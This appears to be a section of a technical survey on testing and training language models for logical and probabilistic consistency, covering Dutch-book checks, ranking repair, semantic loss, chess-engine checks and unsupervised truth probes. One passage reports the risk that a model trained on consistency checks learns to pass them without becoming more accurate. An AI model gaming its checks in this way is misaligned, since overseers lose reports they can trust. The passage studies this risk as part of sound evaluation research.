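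The averages in this example add up to 100%, and Kato proves that they must. If every answer is calibrated, the average answers equal the true frequencies of the events, which are always coherent. Incoherent averages therefore prove that a model is not calibrated, even when nobody knows the outcomes. Exactly one label applies to each item, so the true frequencies sum to 1. Jev's three average answers sum to 1.14, so they exceed the true frequencies by 0.047 on average. Kato developed this idea into statistical tests and applied them to four models, including Jev, on two datasets. Seven of the eight model-dataset pairs reached the final test, and all seven showed some miscalibration.

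### Why coherent models tend to be more accurate

Coherence does not imply accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent. Accurate forecasts can also be incoherent, as the weather example shows for the question about rain. Still, the more coherent models were usually more accurate in both the 2024 experiments by Paleka and colleagues and the 2026 study by Andrews and Sarkar.

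The connection is partly mathematical. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for every incoherent forecast, there is a coherent one that scores better whatever happens, under the Brier score or any other scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. For the ship, the coherent forecast is 45% and 55%, which lowers the sum of the squared errors by 0.005 whether or not the ship docks on Monday.

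But this guaranteed improvement is usually tiny. Dragonevskiy shows that it is at least the squared distance between the forecast and the nearest coherent forecast. For a set of answers with a profit of 0.002, the squared distance is at most 0.000004 per answer, too small to affect a ranking. The theorem matters more for models as incoherent as Mistral Small 3.2, whose answers were off by about 0.2.

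A common cause probably accounts for more of the correlation. Suppose that each stated probability equals the true one plus a separate random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors raise the expected Brier score by 0.1², or 0.01, and also make linked answers inconsistent with each other. In a three-answer check like the stock example, the average profit would be about 0.046. Errors a tenth as large would yield a tenth of the profit but add only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score.

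This would also explain why coherence varied so much more than accuracy. Incoherence grows in proportion to the errors, while the Brier score grows with their square and, for stock returns, is about 0.2 even for an ideal forecaster. Differences between good models therefore barely affect the Brier score but show clearly in the profit. This explanation holds only if the errors differ from question to question. An error shared by all the answers, such as a mistaken belief that the market is about to crash, can leave them coherent but inaccurate.

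High confidence can also make a model look coherent. In Dragonevskiy's experiments, a seven-billion-parameter model showed almost no incoherence but gave most answers with near-maximal confidence. A model that gives an event 100% and its negation 0% leaves no gap for a bettor to exploit, whether it is right or wrong. Comparisons of coherence should therefore report how extreme the probabilities are, or include only answers with similar probabilities, as *Beyond Calibration* did for Jev and Qwen.

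*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) examined a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with a news search. The forecaster's answers were badly incoherent, with an average squared miss of 0.047 on negation pairs, equivalent to about 22 percentage points. Moving every forecast to the nearest consistent one removed all the violations but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%, which suggests that incoherence did not cause most of the forecasting errors.

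## Repairing violations and training them away

People who find a violation can repeat the questions and keep the majority answers, which removes violations caused by random slips. If the contradiction persists, they can repair the answers without changing the model, retrain the model to contradict itself less often, or withhold the answer. Dragonevskiy proposes that a system abstain whenever a Dutch book exists against its answers on closely related claims. This avoids acting on a contradiction, but the user gets no answer.

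### Turning a circle into a ranking

A hospital needs a single queue even if the model's comparisons form a cycle. Suppose the triage model, asked many times, puts patient A before B in 90% of its answers, B before C in 80% and C before A in 60%. The standard repair picks the most likely order, calculating each order's likelihood as the product of the probabilities of all its pairs. The order A, B, C has a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288. The next most likely order is C, A, B, at 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.108. The repair therefore keeps the two stronger preferences and reverses the weakest, putting A before C.

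With more than three items, the most likely order may overrule more preferences than a less likely one. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) gives an example with four items. It measures each preference by its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that preference. The log-odds are 15 for A over B, 8 for A over D, 5 for B over C, 2 for B over D, 6 for D over C and 25 for C over A. The order A, B, D, C overrules only C over A, which has log-odds of 25. The order C, A, B, D overrules both B over C and D over C, but their log-odds add up to only 11. The second order is therefore more likely by a factor of e¹⁴, which is over a million.

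Finding the most likely order is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every long list. Liu and colleagues found a fast exact method for the case where two numbers, x and y, describe each item, and the log-odds of i over j are

xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ.

In the example, A is (4, −3), B is (1, 3), C is (−3, −4) and D is (0, 2). The method draws each item as an arrow and adds a fifth arrow, (−2, 2), so that the five placed end to end return to their starting point. It then sorts the arrows counterclockwise by direction and reads off the items after the added arrow, giving C, A, B, D. This works because the log-odds of all the pairs in an order add up to twice the signed area of the shape the arrows enclose, and sorting by direction makes that area as large as possible.

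The method also shows how much more likely the top order is than the others. Here it is about seven times as likely as the runner-up, C, A, D, B. When the gap is small, the choice between the top two orders is nearly arbitrary, and users of the ranking should know this.

Real comparisons only roughly fit the two-number description. Liu and colleagues took published scores from ten judges and built 3,600 sets, each with one judge, five questions and seven systems of similar ability. About 35% of the sets contained a circular triad. In those sets, the two-number method's shortfall from the best possible order was 44% smaller than that of a common shortcut that adds up each item's log-odds. Over all the sets, counting wins did slightly better than the two-number method.

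For lists this short, a tester can search for the exact best order. Liu and colleagues did this for 18 items in less than half a second. The fast method is more useful for long lists, but it needs an answer for every pair, and testers of long lists usually ask about only some pairs. It also maximises agreement with the judge's comparisons, so the ranking reflects the judge's biases.

### Ties, filters and several judges

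Wang and colleagues traced most violations to ties, which their method, TrustJudge, breaks using the judge's probabilities. Suppose the judge gives answer X 50%, answer Y 30% and a tie 20% when X comes first. When Y comes first, it gives X 25%, Y 55% and a tie 20%. The two verdicts disagree, so the usual procedure records a tie. TrustJudge adds the probabilities from both orders, getting 75 for X, 85 for Y and 40 for a tie, and records a win for Y.

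With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this cut the violation rate on sets of five answers from 15.2% to 4.4%, and agreement with human-checked verdicts rose from 80.4% to 81.6%. For the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the violation rate fell from 54.7% to 17.8% and agreement rose from 72.1% to 78.9%. Part of the gain in agreement comes from the scoring, which counts a tie as wrong whenever the reference verdict names a winner, so even breaking those ties by coin flip would raise the score.

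Another approach discards the comparisons that conflict most. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each of 80 questions. With the originals, this gave 50 versions in each of eight categories. For each version, a judge compared the answers of 20 models in all 190 pairs. In every category, the researchers kept the 25 versions with the fewest circles of three or four models and built rankings from samples of 20 of these.

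They compared the result with a public leaderboard, using a distance where 0 means identical rankings and 1 means reversed ones. With GPT-5 as the judge, the average distance was 0.056 with the filter and 0.068 without it. Almost all of this gain came from two categories, information extraction and writing, while gains and losses cancelled out in the other six. When the researchers kept at most two versions of each question, the distance was 0.070, so the filter may help mainly by favouring some questions over others. The filter also misses any bias that produces no circles, such as a preference for longer answers.

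A tester with several judges can give more weight to those whose comparisons fit a single ranking. *Who can we trust?* adds a number for each judge to the Bradley-Terry-Luce model to measure how sharply that judge's probabilities respond to differences between items. The method estimates these numbers and the ranking together, without human labels. It consistently beat plain averaging on benchmarks for generated text, and the weights correlated strongly with how rarely each judge's preferences formed circles. A judge with a steady bias would also get a high weight.

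### Moving probabilities to the nearest coherent set

The natural way to repair inconsistent probabilities is to change them as little as possible until some probability distribution fits them all. The result depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a model gives an event 89% and its negation 1%. Minimizing the sum of squared changes adds five points to each, giving 94% and 6%.

The market-maker score of Paleka and colleagues leads to a different repair, because the bettor's most profitable trades move the prices to a new, coherent set. For an event and its negation, the repaired odds are the geometric mean of the odds implied by the two answers. The answer of 89% for the event means odds of 8.1 to 1 in favour, and the answer of 1% for its negation implies odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the event. The geometric mean is √(8.1 × 99), or about 28.3 to 1, so the repaired forecast is 96.6% for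 the event and 3.4% for its negation.

Neither repair uses information about which answer was wrong. Suppose a model gives an event 90% and its negation 60%. The least-squares repair lowers both by 25 points, to 65% and 35%. If the event happens, the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.37 to 0.245, but the squared error of the first answer rises from 0.01 to 0.12. The sum falls by the same amount if the event does not happen. The improvement is guaranteed only for the set as a whole, so a user who needs just one of the answers may end up with a worse one.

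The guarantee also covers only squared error, so a repair can reduce the share of answers on the right side of 50%. Suppose a model assigns a true statement a probability of 55% in one wording and 35% in another. Moving both to 45% lowers the total squared error but puts both answers on the wrong side.

Dragonevskiy tried the least-disruptive repair on the raw answers of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to 412 statements. It raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a statement and its negation, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that put the same statement in two formats. With so few statements the drop may be chance, but one would expect it from a model barely better than guessing, since averaging two poor answers need not produce a good one.

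### Correcting forecasts by arbitrage

Users usually ask one question, not a linked set, so Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to write the linked questions itself. It gets a separate forecast for each, finds the bettor's best trades and returns the corrected probability for the original question.

This does not guarantee consistent answers. Suppose the base model gives a question 50%, its paraphrase 60% and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 70%. ArbitrageForecaster answers the original question by combining the first two figures, which gives about 55%. It answers the paraphrase by combining the last two, which gives about 65%. Negation works better because negating a question twice gives back the original, so ArbitrageForecaster combines the same two forecasts whether it is asked the question or its negation.

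The forecaster can also repeat the correction, starting from its own corrected answers. Each round of correction by negation doubles the number of forecasts, so four rounds take 16 forecasts for one question. Paleka and colleagues tested up to four rounds with GPT-4o-mini as the base model. Consistency improved on the kind of check used for the correction, and more rounds improved it further. The gain was largest for negation, smaller for paraphrase and smallest for expected evidence. Correcting for negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both checks.

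The gains did not reliably carry over to other kinds of check or to forecasting accuracy. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the experiments covered only a few combinations. A stronger forecaster might behave differently. But a correction that only compares a model's answers with each other adds no new evidence about the event, so there is no strong reason to expect a large gain in accuracy.

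### Solving for the most plausible beliefs

Repairing inconsistent yes-or-no answers means reversing some of them. BeliefBank (Kassner et al., 2021) stored a model's answers with its confidence in each, and used a weighted MaxSAT solver to choose which to reverse. The solver looks for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty for broken rules and reversed answers, and the penalty for reversing an answer is larger if the model was more confident in it.

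Suppose a model's answers include "a poodle is a dog", with a confidence weight of 9, and "a poodle is not a mammal", with a weight of 6. If the rule that dogs are mammals is firm, one of the answers has to change. The solver reverses the second because its weight is lower. Now suppose there is a third answer, "a poodle has no backbone", with a weight of 5, and another firm rule that dogs have backbones. Keeping "a poodle is a dog" would now mean reversing two answers with a combined weight of 11, so the solver reverses this correct answer, which has a weight of 9, and keeps the two related mistakes.

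BeliefBank also put relevant stored beliefs into the prompt when it asked the model further questions. Kassner and colleagues reported that the two mechanisms improved both consistency and accuracy in their controlled setting. ConCoRD, which Mitchell and colleagues published in 2022, removed the need for a hand-checked list of rules. A second model judged which candidate answers supported or contradicted each other, and a solver chose the best combination. Any mistakes the second model makes become false rules.

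These systems leave the language model unchanged, so the repair has to run every time. It also works only when the system holds answers to related questions. Training takes a lot of resources up front, but afterwards the model can answer a single question without extra calls.

### The semantic loss and its shortcuts

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. The semantic loss turns a logical requirement into such a number. Richardson and colleagues define it as

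loss = −log(probability that the requirement holds),

where the probability comes from weighted model counting, as in their tests of base models. The loss is zero if the requirement is certain to hold and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Suppose a model gives "a poodle is a dog" 90% and "a poodle is a mammal" 20%. The implication fails only if the first statement is true and the second false, which has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. It therefore holds with probability 0.28, which gives a loss of 1.27. Raising the second figure to 90% reduces the loss to 0.094, but lowering the first to 10% reduces it to 0.083. The loss is therefore slightly lower if the model forgets that a poodle is a dog than if it learns that a poodle is a mammal. A model that gave every premise a probability of 0 would have no loss on implications.

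Negation has a different shortcut. Used alone, its loss pushes a model towards confident answers, whether or not they are right. The loss depends on the probability that exactly one of the two statements is true, calculated as if they were independent. If a model gives an uncertain event and its negation 50% each, that probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. A model that is certain of the wrong answer gives 100% and 0% and has no loss.

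Richardson and colleagues show that ordinary training on text is a special case of the semantic loss, in which the requirement is that every word that actually came next is acceptable. For n words, only one of the 2ⁿ combinations of true and false meets this requirement, so the model has no easy way to satisfy it. An implication among three answers holds in seven of the eight combinations, and most of these teach the model nothing useful. The researchers suggest that this difference may partly explain why ordinary training teaches models so much.

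One defence is to train on known facts at the same time, so that the model is penalised for denying, for example, that a poodle is a dog. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari introduced LoCo-LMs in 2024, training them with a semantic loss and a fixed set of facts and rules. They reported that the models also became more consistent on similar facts outside the training set. Transfer to new facts is easier than transfer to a new kind of logical requirement.

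REPAIR, a method from the 2025 paper *Aligning with Logic*, changes the training data instead of the loss. It refines a set of pairwise preferences so that they no longer conflict, then trains the model on the refined set. *Who can we trust?* cites it as evidence that enforcing transitivity makes a model's comparisons more coherent. *Aligning with Logic* also reported that the model's agreement with human preferences did not drop. The refined data can still carry the bias of the original preferences, because a ranking can be biased and contain no cycles.

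### Training against a bettor

Andrews proposes using the profit of the best Dutch book as a training penalty. Unlike the semantic loss, this penalty is zero for a model that honestly answers 50% to both an event and its negation. The penalty does not specify which probabilities the model should hold, so Andrews recommends it as a supplement to other training signals.

Dragonevskiy gives a reason why ordinary training may not be enough. Suppose half of the authors in a body of text believe a claim and half reject it. Of those who believe it, 70% write formally, and of those who reject it, 70% write informally. A model that predicts this text perfectly will assign the claim a probability of 70% when the question is formal and 30% when it is informal. A bettor who buys half a unit of the bet at 0.3 and sells half a unit at 0.7 makes a sure profit of 0.2. Training on more text of the same kind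 cannot remove the gap, because the model already predicts that text correctly. Although style helps predict which group wrote a passage, the style of a user's question is no evidence about whether the claim is true.

Dragonevskiy's experiments added a bettor's profit to the loss while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on yes-or-no facts. The bettor could exploit inconsistencies between a statement and its negation, and between a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. In the first experiment, the bettor's profit on these checks fell sharply, but in two of the four runs the final model answered reasoning questions no better than chance. Some models gave 50% for everything, while others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but no longer matched the truth.

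The second experiment added an anchor, which penalizes squared error on statements whose truth is known. It also used a smaller weight on the bettor's profit, although a few runs with the original weight and the anchor were stable too. The table shows averages over ten runs for facts only and for the profit penalty with the anchor, and over four runs for the profit penalty without the anchor.

| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Penalty, no anchor | Penalty and anchor |
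|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Profit across formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Profit on transitivity (not trained) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 78.9% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 70.4% | 91.4% |

Training on facts alone made the model far more accurate but less consistent. The penalty, used with the anchor, removed nearly all the inconsistency on negation and left accuracy close to that of the model trained on facts alone. Both differences in accuracy are within the variation between runs, so the experiment shows that greater consistency did little harm to accuracy, but not that it improved it.

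The anchor caused part of the improvement on negation, because it gives the model the right answer for both a statement and its negation. Without the bettor, it reduced the profit on negation from 0.282 to 0.118. It did not reduce the profit across formats, so the improvement there came from the penalty.

Transfer to untrained checks was limited. Averaged over the ten runs, the profit on transitivity fell below its starting value, but that value was already close to zero. In the first experiment, the profit on "and" questions was 0.070 before training, 0.118 after training on facts alone and 0.069 after training with the penalty. The penalty kept the model from getting worse on these questions but did not make it better.

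With a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, the profit on negation was almost exactly zero for the wording used in training. For a new wording it was about 0.005, against 0.126 for a model trained without the penalty. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to the new wording, but part of it was specific to the training wording.

The method was less stable on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy on facts collapsed to 51% in one of four runs. A smaller penalty or a stronger anchor prevented this in four later runs. All the models are small by current standards, the questions come from templates, and the work has had no outside peer review. The results are good evidence that the penalty needs an anchor, since the failure without one was large and Dragonevskiy had predicted it. They provide little evidence about how a frontier model would respond.

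### Consistency as a by-product

Training can also improve consistency without aiming at it. Andrews reports that in 2025 Chandak and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions. The model's violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark fell, although the training did not use its consistency checks. If a model's errors differ from question to question, reducing them also makes its answers to linked questions more consistent.

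Andrews also describes a study in which Qiu and colleagues trained models to copy the predictions of a program that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule. The models improved, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. Like Chandak and colleagues, they took the training signal from outside the model, whereas a consistency penalty only compares the model's answers with one another. Outcomes are the better signal where they exist, but for many of the questions where consistency checks are attractive, they arrive late or never.

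Chandak and colleagues did not use the checks in training, so the fall in violations is evidence of better forecasting. If they had, any of the shortcuts could have caused the same fall.

### Keeping some checks out of training

A consistency check is informative because a model with small errors tends to pass it. But a model trained on the check can learn to pass without becoming more accurate. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Paleka and colleagues warn of this risk because their ArbitrageForecaster became more consistent without forecasting better.

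They suggest drawing a random selection of checks for each training question, which makes it harder to satisfy one check with a trick that fails the others. They also suggest training an opponent to find checks that the model will fail. Dragonevskiy built a simple version of this opponent, a small network that divided its stake among eight possible bets. Four were sound, and the other four rested on a false logical relation and could not guarantee a profit. The network was not told which bets were sound, but it learned to put 75% of its stake on them. Training against it reduced inconsistency on negation as much as training against a perfect bettor did.

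Even when a model is trained on varied checks, the tester has to keep something out of training to have an independent test. Holding back individual questions is easiest and shows whether the model has memorised its training examples. Holding back a wording shows whether the model has learned a particular phrase, as Phi-3.5-mini partly had. Holding back a whole kind of check is the most demanding test, and ArbitrageForecaster showed no reliable gain on it.

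The choice of check to hold back from training matters, because some checks follow from others. "P or Q" means the same as "not (not P and not Q)", so a model that has learned to be consistent on negation and "and" has already learned what it needs for "or". A conditional check is a better candidate because it asks for the chance of Q given P, which the negation and "and" checks do not. It also catches a forecaster who answers 50% to everything.

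Held-out checks lose their value if developers keep using them to choose between models. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model, all with a true violation rate of 5%, and tests each on the same 200 held-out sets of questions. By luck alone, the best version will typically show a rate of about 2.5%. If the team reports that rate, it will appear to have halved the violation rate when nothing has changed. The team can avoid this by choosing the version on one group of held-out sets and measuring its violation rate once on another.

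## Whether passing the checks can stand in for being right

A held-out check measures how often a model contradicts itself on questions its training did not cover. Users mostly want to know whether the answers are right. A violation shows that at least one of the linked answers is wrong, but a pass does not show that they are all right, because wrong answers can also be consistent with each other.

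Suppose a model contradicts itself on 10% of negation pairs. Exactly one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 5% of all the answers are wrong. In the other 90% of pairs, the answers are either both right or both wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. If the model passed every pair, its error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. More generally, if a fraction v of non-overlapping sets of k answers are inconsistent, at least v/k of the answers are wrong.

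### Wrong answers that fit together

A triage model that always puts the less urgent patient first produces no circular triads. Its coefficient of consistency is 1, and its rankings agree perfectly from one run to the next. More comparisons won't reveal the error unless a doctor checks at least one of them.

Checks on three answers catch some errors of this kind. Suppose P is true, Q is false, and a model gives the wrong answer to every yes-or-no question. It says no to P, yes to Q and yes to "P and Q", which is a contradiction because it accepts "P and Q" while rejecting P. But a model that is wrong only about the basic claims, and reasons correctly from them, passes every logical check. Ten unrelated claims allow 1,024 consistent sets of yes-or-no answers, only one of which is entirely right. Ten patients can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways without the ranking becoming circular.

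Coherent probabilities can also be wrong. A forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Andrews describes a stricter test, due to Echenique and Saito (2015), that examines beliefs and choices together. The model divides a budget among securities that each pay out in one state of the world, at several sets of prices. It passes exactly when one set of beliefs and one utility function (with diminishing returns to money) would lead to all its choices. An adviser who is 99% sure of a market crash tomorrow, and invests accordingly, passes. Andrews points out that a model with a perfect score could have terrible beliefs and terrible goals.

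Coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate, but consistency checks miss errors that a model repeats in every wording. Suppose a model has learned 20% of its facts wrongly and gives the same wrong answers however the questions are worded, apart from random slips on 1% of all its answers. It contradicts itself on about 2% of negation pairs, which suggests an error rate of 1%, but its true error rate is about 21%.

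### A chess engine that nobody can mark

Fluri and colleagues wanted to test systems that are better than any human judge, and in 2023 chess engines were the obvious choice. Although playing games shows how strong an engine is, no human can say whether its evaluation of a difficult position is correct. They therefore tested whether the evaluations of related positions agreed.

Their main subject was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). They applied four checks:

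- In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing of substance, so the evaluation should stay the same.
- The evaluation should hardly change after the engine's own recommended move, since the engine is supposed to assume the best play anyway.
- When a player has only one legal move, the evaluations before and after it should match.
- Exchanging the two sides' pieces, with everything else mirrored to suit, should leave the evaluation unchanged for the player to move.

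The table gives the share of positions where the two evaluations differed by more than each threshold.

| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | < 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
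| Sides exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Small differences are normal and harmless, because the game is slightly closer to its end after a recommended move. Differences above 0.75 are blunders, and they occurred in about 40 of the 200,000 positions (0.02%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move it estimated the chance at 0%, because the move gave White an opportunity for checkmate. At least one of the two evaluations must have been badly wrong.

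More search reduced failures, but slowly. When Fluri and colleagues let the engine examine eight times as many positions before answering, failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The relation was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. If it continued, cutting failures a thousandfold would take between 2,000 and 500,000 times as much search.

Random sampling also understated the worst failures. Fluri and colleagues replaced it with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions with the largest inconsistencies and varies them to find larger ones. At 1,600 search steps, 0.01% of random positions had a difference above 0.75 when rotated or reflected, compared with 0.09%, 0.2% and 0.08% in three runs of the algorithm. The algorithm found fewer differences above 0.05 than random sampling did (about 9% against 15%), presumably because it selects for large ones.

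Stockfish, another leading engine, also failed all four checks on some positions, although its scores are on a different scale. A useless engine that rated every position as a draw would have passed every check at every threshold.

### Forecasts and bail decisions

The same study tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on forecasting, with 1,220 questions in four groups. It scored each violation between 0 and 1, and the table counts those above 0.2.

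| Check | Sets | Answers in a set | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 175 | 2 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Four wordings of one question | 104 | 4 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A quantity that can only rise, or only fall, over five dates | 50 | 5 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: p(A given B) × p(B) = p(B given A) × p(A) | 51 | 4 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Only the Bayes' rule check needs more than two answers to show a contradiction. If the four wordings contradict each other, at least one pair of them does, and two dates are enough to show a record getting worse over time, so both checks have k = 2. The chess checks also have k = 2, even though the rotated-board test compares eight evaluations.

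Fluri and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo except on Bayes' rule, and suggested that complex checks may keep exposing failures as models improve. The data support this only weakly. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 counts as a strong violation, compared with 0.2 for negation. The gap between the models is also only five sets out of 51. Later work on forecasting has nonetheless moved towards larger sets of answers. Seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues published in 2024 involve three or four answers, and the linear program of Andrews and Sarkar tests all the answers at once.

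Fluri and colleagues asked the models identical questions four times and found that chance explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the paraphrase test. They also told the models to write out the opposite question and answer both together. With that instruction, GPT-4's strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule.

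The last set of tests used court decisions. Fluri and colleagues took 1,560 suspects from American criminal records and wrote ten variations of each, making the record clearly better or clearly worse. For 78 suspects (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail but granted it when the record was worse. A smaller model predicted violations of the European Convention on Human Rights, and rewording a random fact in a case rarely changed its prediction. When the researchers reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. As in chess, searching harder for failures found more of them.

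The method also does not apply to forecasts that change what they predict. If a widely trusted model gives a bank a 90% chance of collapse, customers may withdraw their money and make it collapse. If it gives 2%, the bank may survive. Either forecast could be accurate once published, so their disagreement does not prove that one is wrong.

### Probing for truth inside the model

Some researchers have used consistency to look for what a model internally represents as true, rather than to compare its answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that truth obeys logical rules that few other features of a text obey. Its method, contrast-consistent search, gives the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally.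 It then subtracts the average activations for each ending, so that the words "Yes" and "No" do not themselves stand out.

A probe, which is a small classifier, then turns each set of activations into a probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand term penalises the easy solution of giving 50% to everything. Training uses no correct answers.

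On ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after a correction for bias. Probes trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy changed little, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

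Swapping the two sides of the probe leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't be used to tell which side means "true". In the same way, the model that inverts every answer passes every negation test. Burns and colleagues scored each probe by whichever labelling was more accurate, and pointed out that conjunctions could in principle show which side means "true".

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, even one unrelated to truth. Let h be such a property, for example whether the question has an even number of letters, with h = 1 for yes and h = 0 for no. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. A probe for even numbers of letters therefore does as well on this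 loss as a probe for truth.

The proof shows that such probes exist, and experiments showed that training finds some of them. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of film reviews and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive dropped to 50%, and many of them instead identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt contained the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes' outputs matched her opinion instead of the review's. The method also agreed closely with principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the direction in which data vary most, which ignores consistency. The consistency requirement therefore apparently had little effect on the result. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*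 (2024) adds that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge.

More requirements would rule out the silliest candidates. Having an even number of letters fails the rule for "and", because joining two even-length claims with that three-letter word gives an odd count. Alice's opinions are harder to rule out. If she has a coherent view of the world, they satisfy negation, conjunction and every other rule of logic, since they describe a way the world could be. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because doing so helps predict what they write. Adding rules narrows the candidates to coherent points of view, but logic cannot determine which one is true, or even which one is the model's own.

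### Choosing the labels that fit together best

Other methods choose a whole set of answers for its coherence. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced internal coherence maximization, which starts with a pretrained model and unlabeled questions. In the version for large datasets, the model labels every question, and the algorithm resolves any contradictions between linked questions. It then divides the data into parts, keeping linked questions together. For each part, a copy of the model trains on the other parts and relabels that one, and the algorithm resolves contradictions again. The model then trains on all the new labels, and the process repeats. The method keeps a label if the model can predict it from the other labels.

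*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several related ones, including debate between models, have matched training on correct labels. That is much better than logical consistency alone would suggest, since a set of answers can be consistent and still wrong. The method does well because "coherence" here means the joint probability that the pretrained model gives to all the answers together, which favors the answers that best fit the model's pretraining text. People wrote that text, and much of it is true, so pretraining has already supplied most of the supervision. The paper itself describes the overall procedure as semi-supervised.

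A simpler form of the same idea measures confidence by how much repeated answers agree. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested the assumption behind it on eight datasets of questions, summaries and database queries. They drew many answers to each question and checked whether correct answers resembled the others more than incorrect ones did, which was common across the datasets. In the examples they plotted, correct answers formed a cluster and wrong ones were scattered around it. A question usually has many more possible wrong answers than right ones, so agreement is evidence of correctness as long as the wrong answers differ from each other.

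### When the errors also agree

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared the effects of random and systematic errors in training data. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition the errors were random. In the other, a single false rule produced every error for a given type of problem, like a pupil always forgetting to change the sign when moving a term across an equation.

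Krestnikov measured the probability a model gave the correct solution as a share of its combined probability for that solution and every wrong one the error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, giving the correct solution more probability than its frequency would predict. With the single false rule it scored 48.8%, and smaller models scored between 43.5% and 46.4%. The false solutions were slightly shorter, which accounts for most of the shortfall. In a further experiment with models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, scores with the false rule stayed between 49.3% and 50.7%.

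Models then favored the more frequent rule. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, they preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when it supplied 80%, they preferred it in 90%. When names were replaced consistently across a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, such as "Japan" for every "France", models also showed no preference for the originals.

One false rule did not fit the pattern. It corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, and the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 55.6% of the time. The reason is still unclear. Krestnikov has also withdrawn an earlier claim that models resist more complicated false rules more strongly. The models are tiny by current standards, and he makes no claims about commercial systems. Still, the results suggest that next-token training does not by itself remove a systematic, widespread error. If the error remains,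 a method that selects the most coherent answers will be as likely to return it as the truth.

### What disagreement between judges proves

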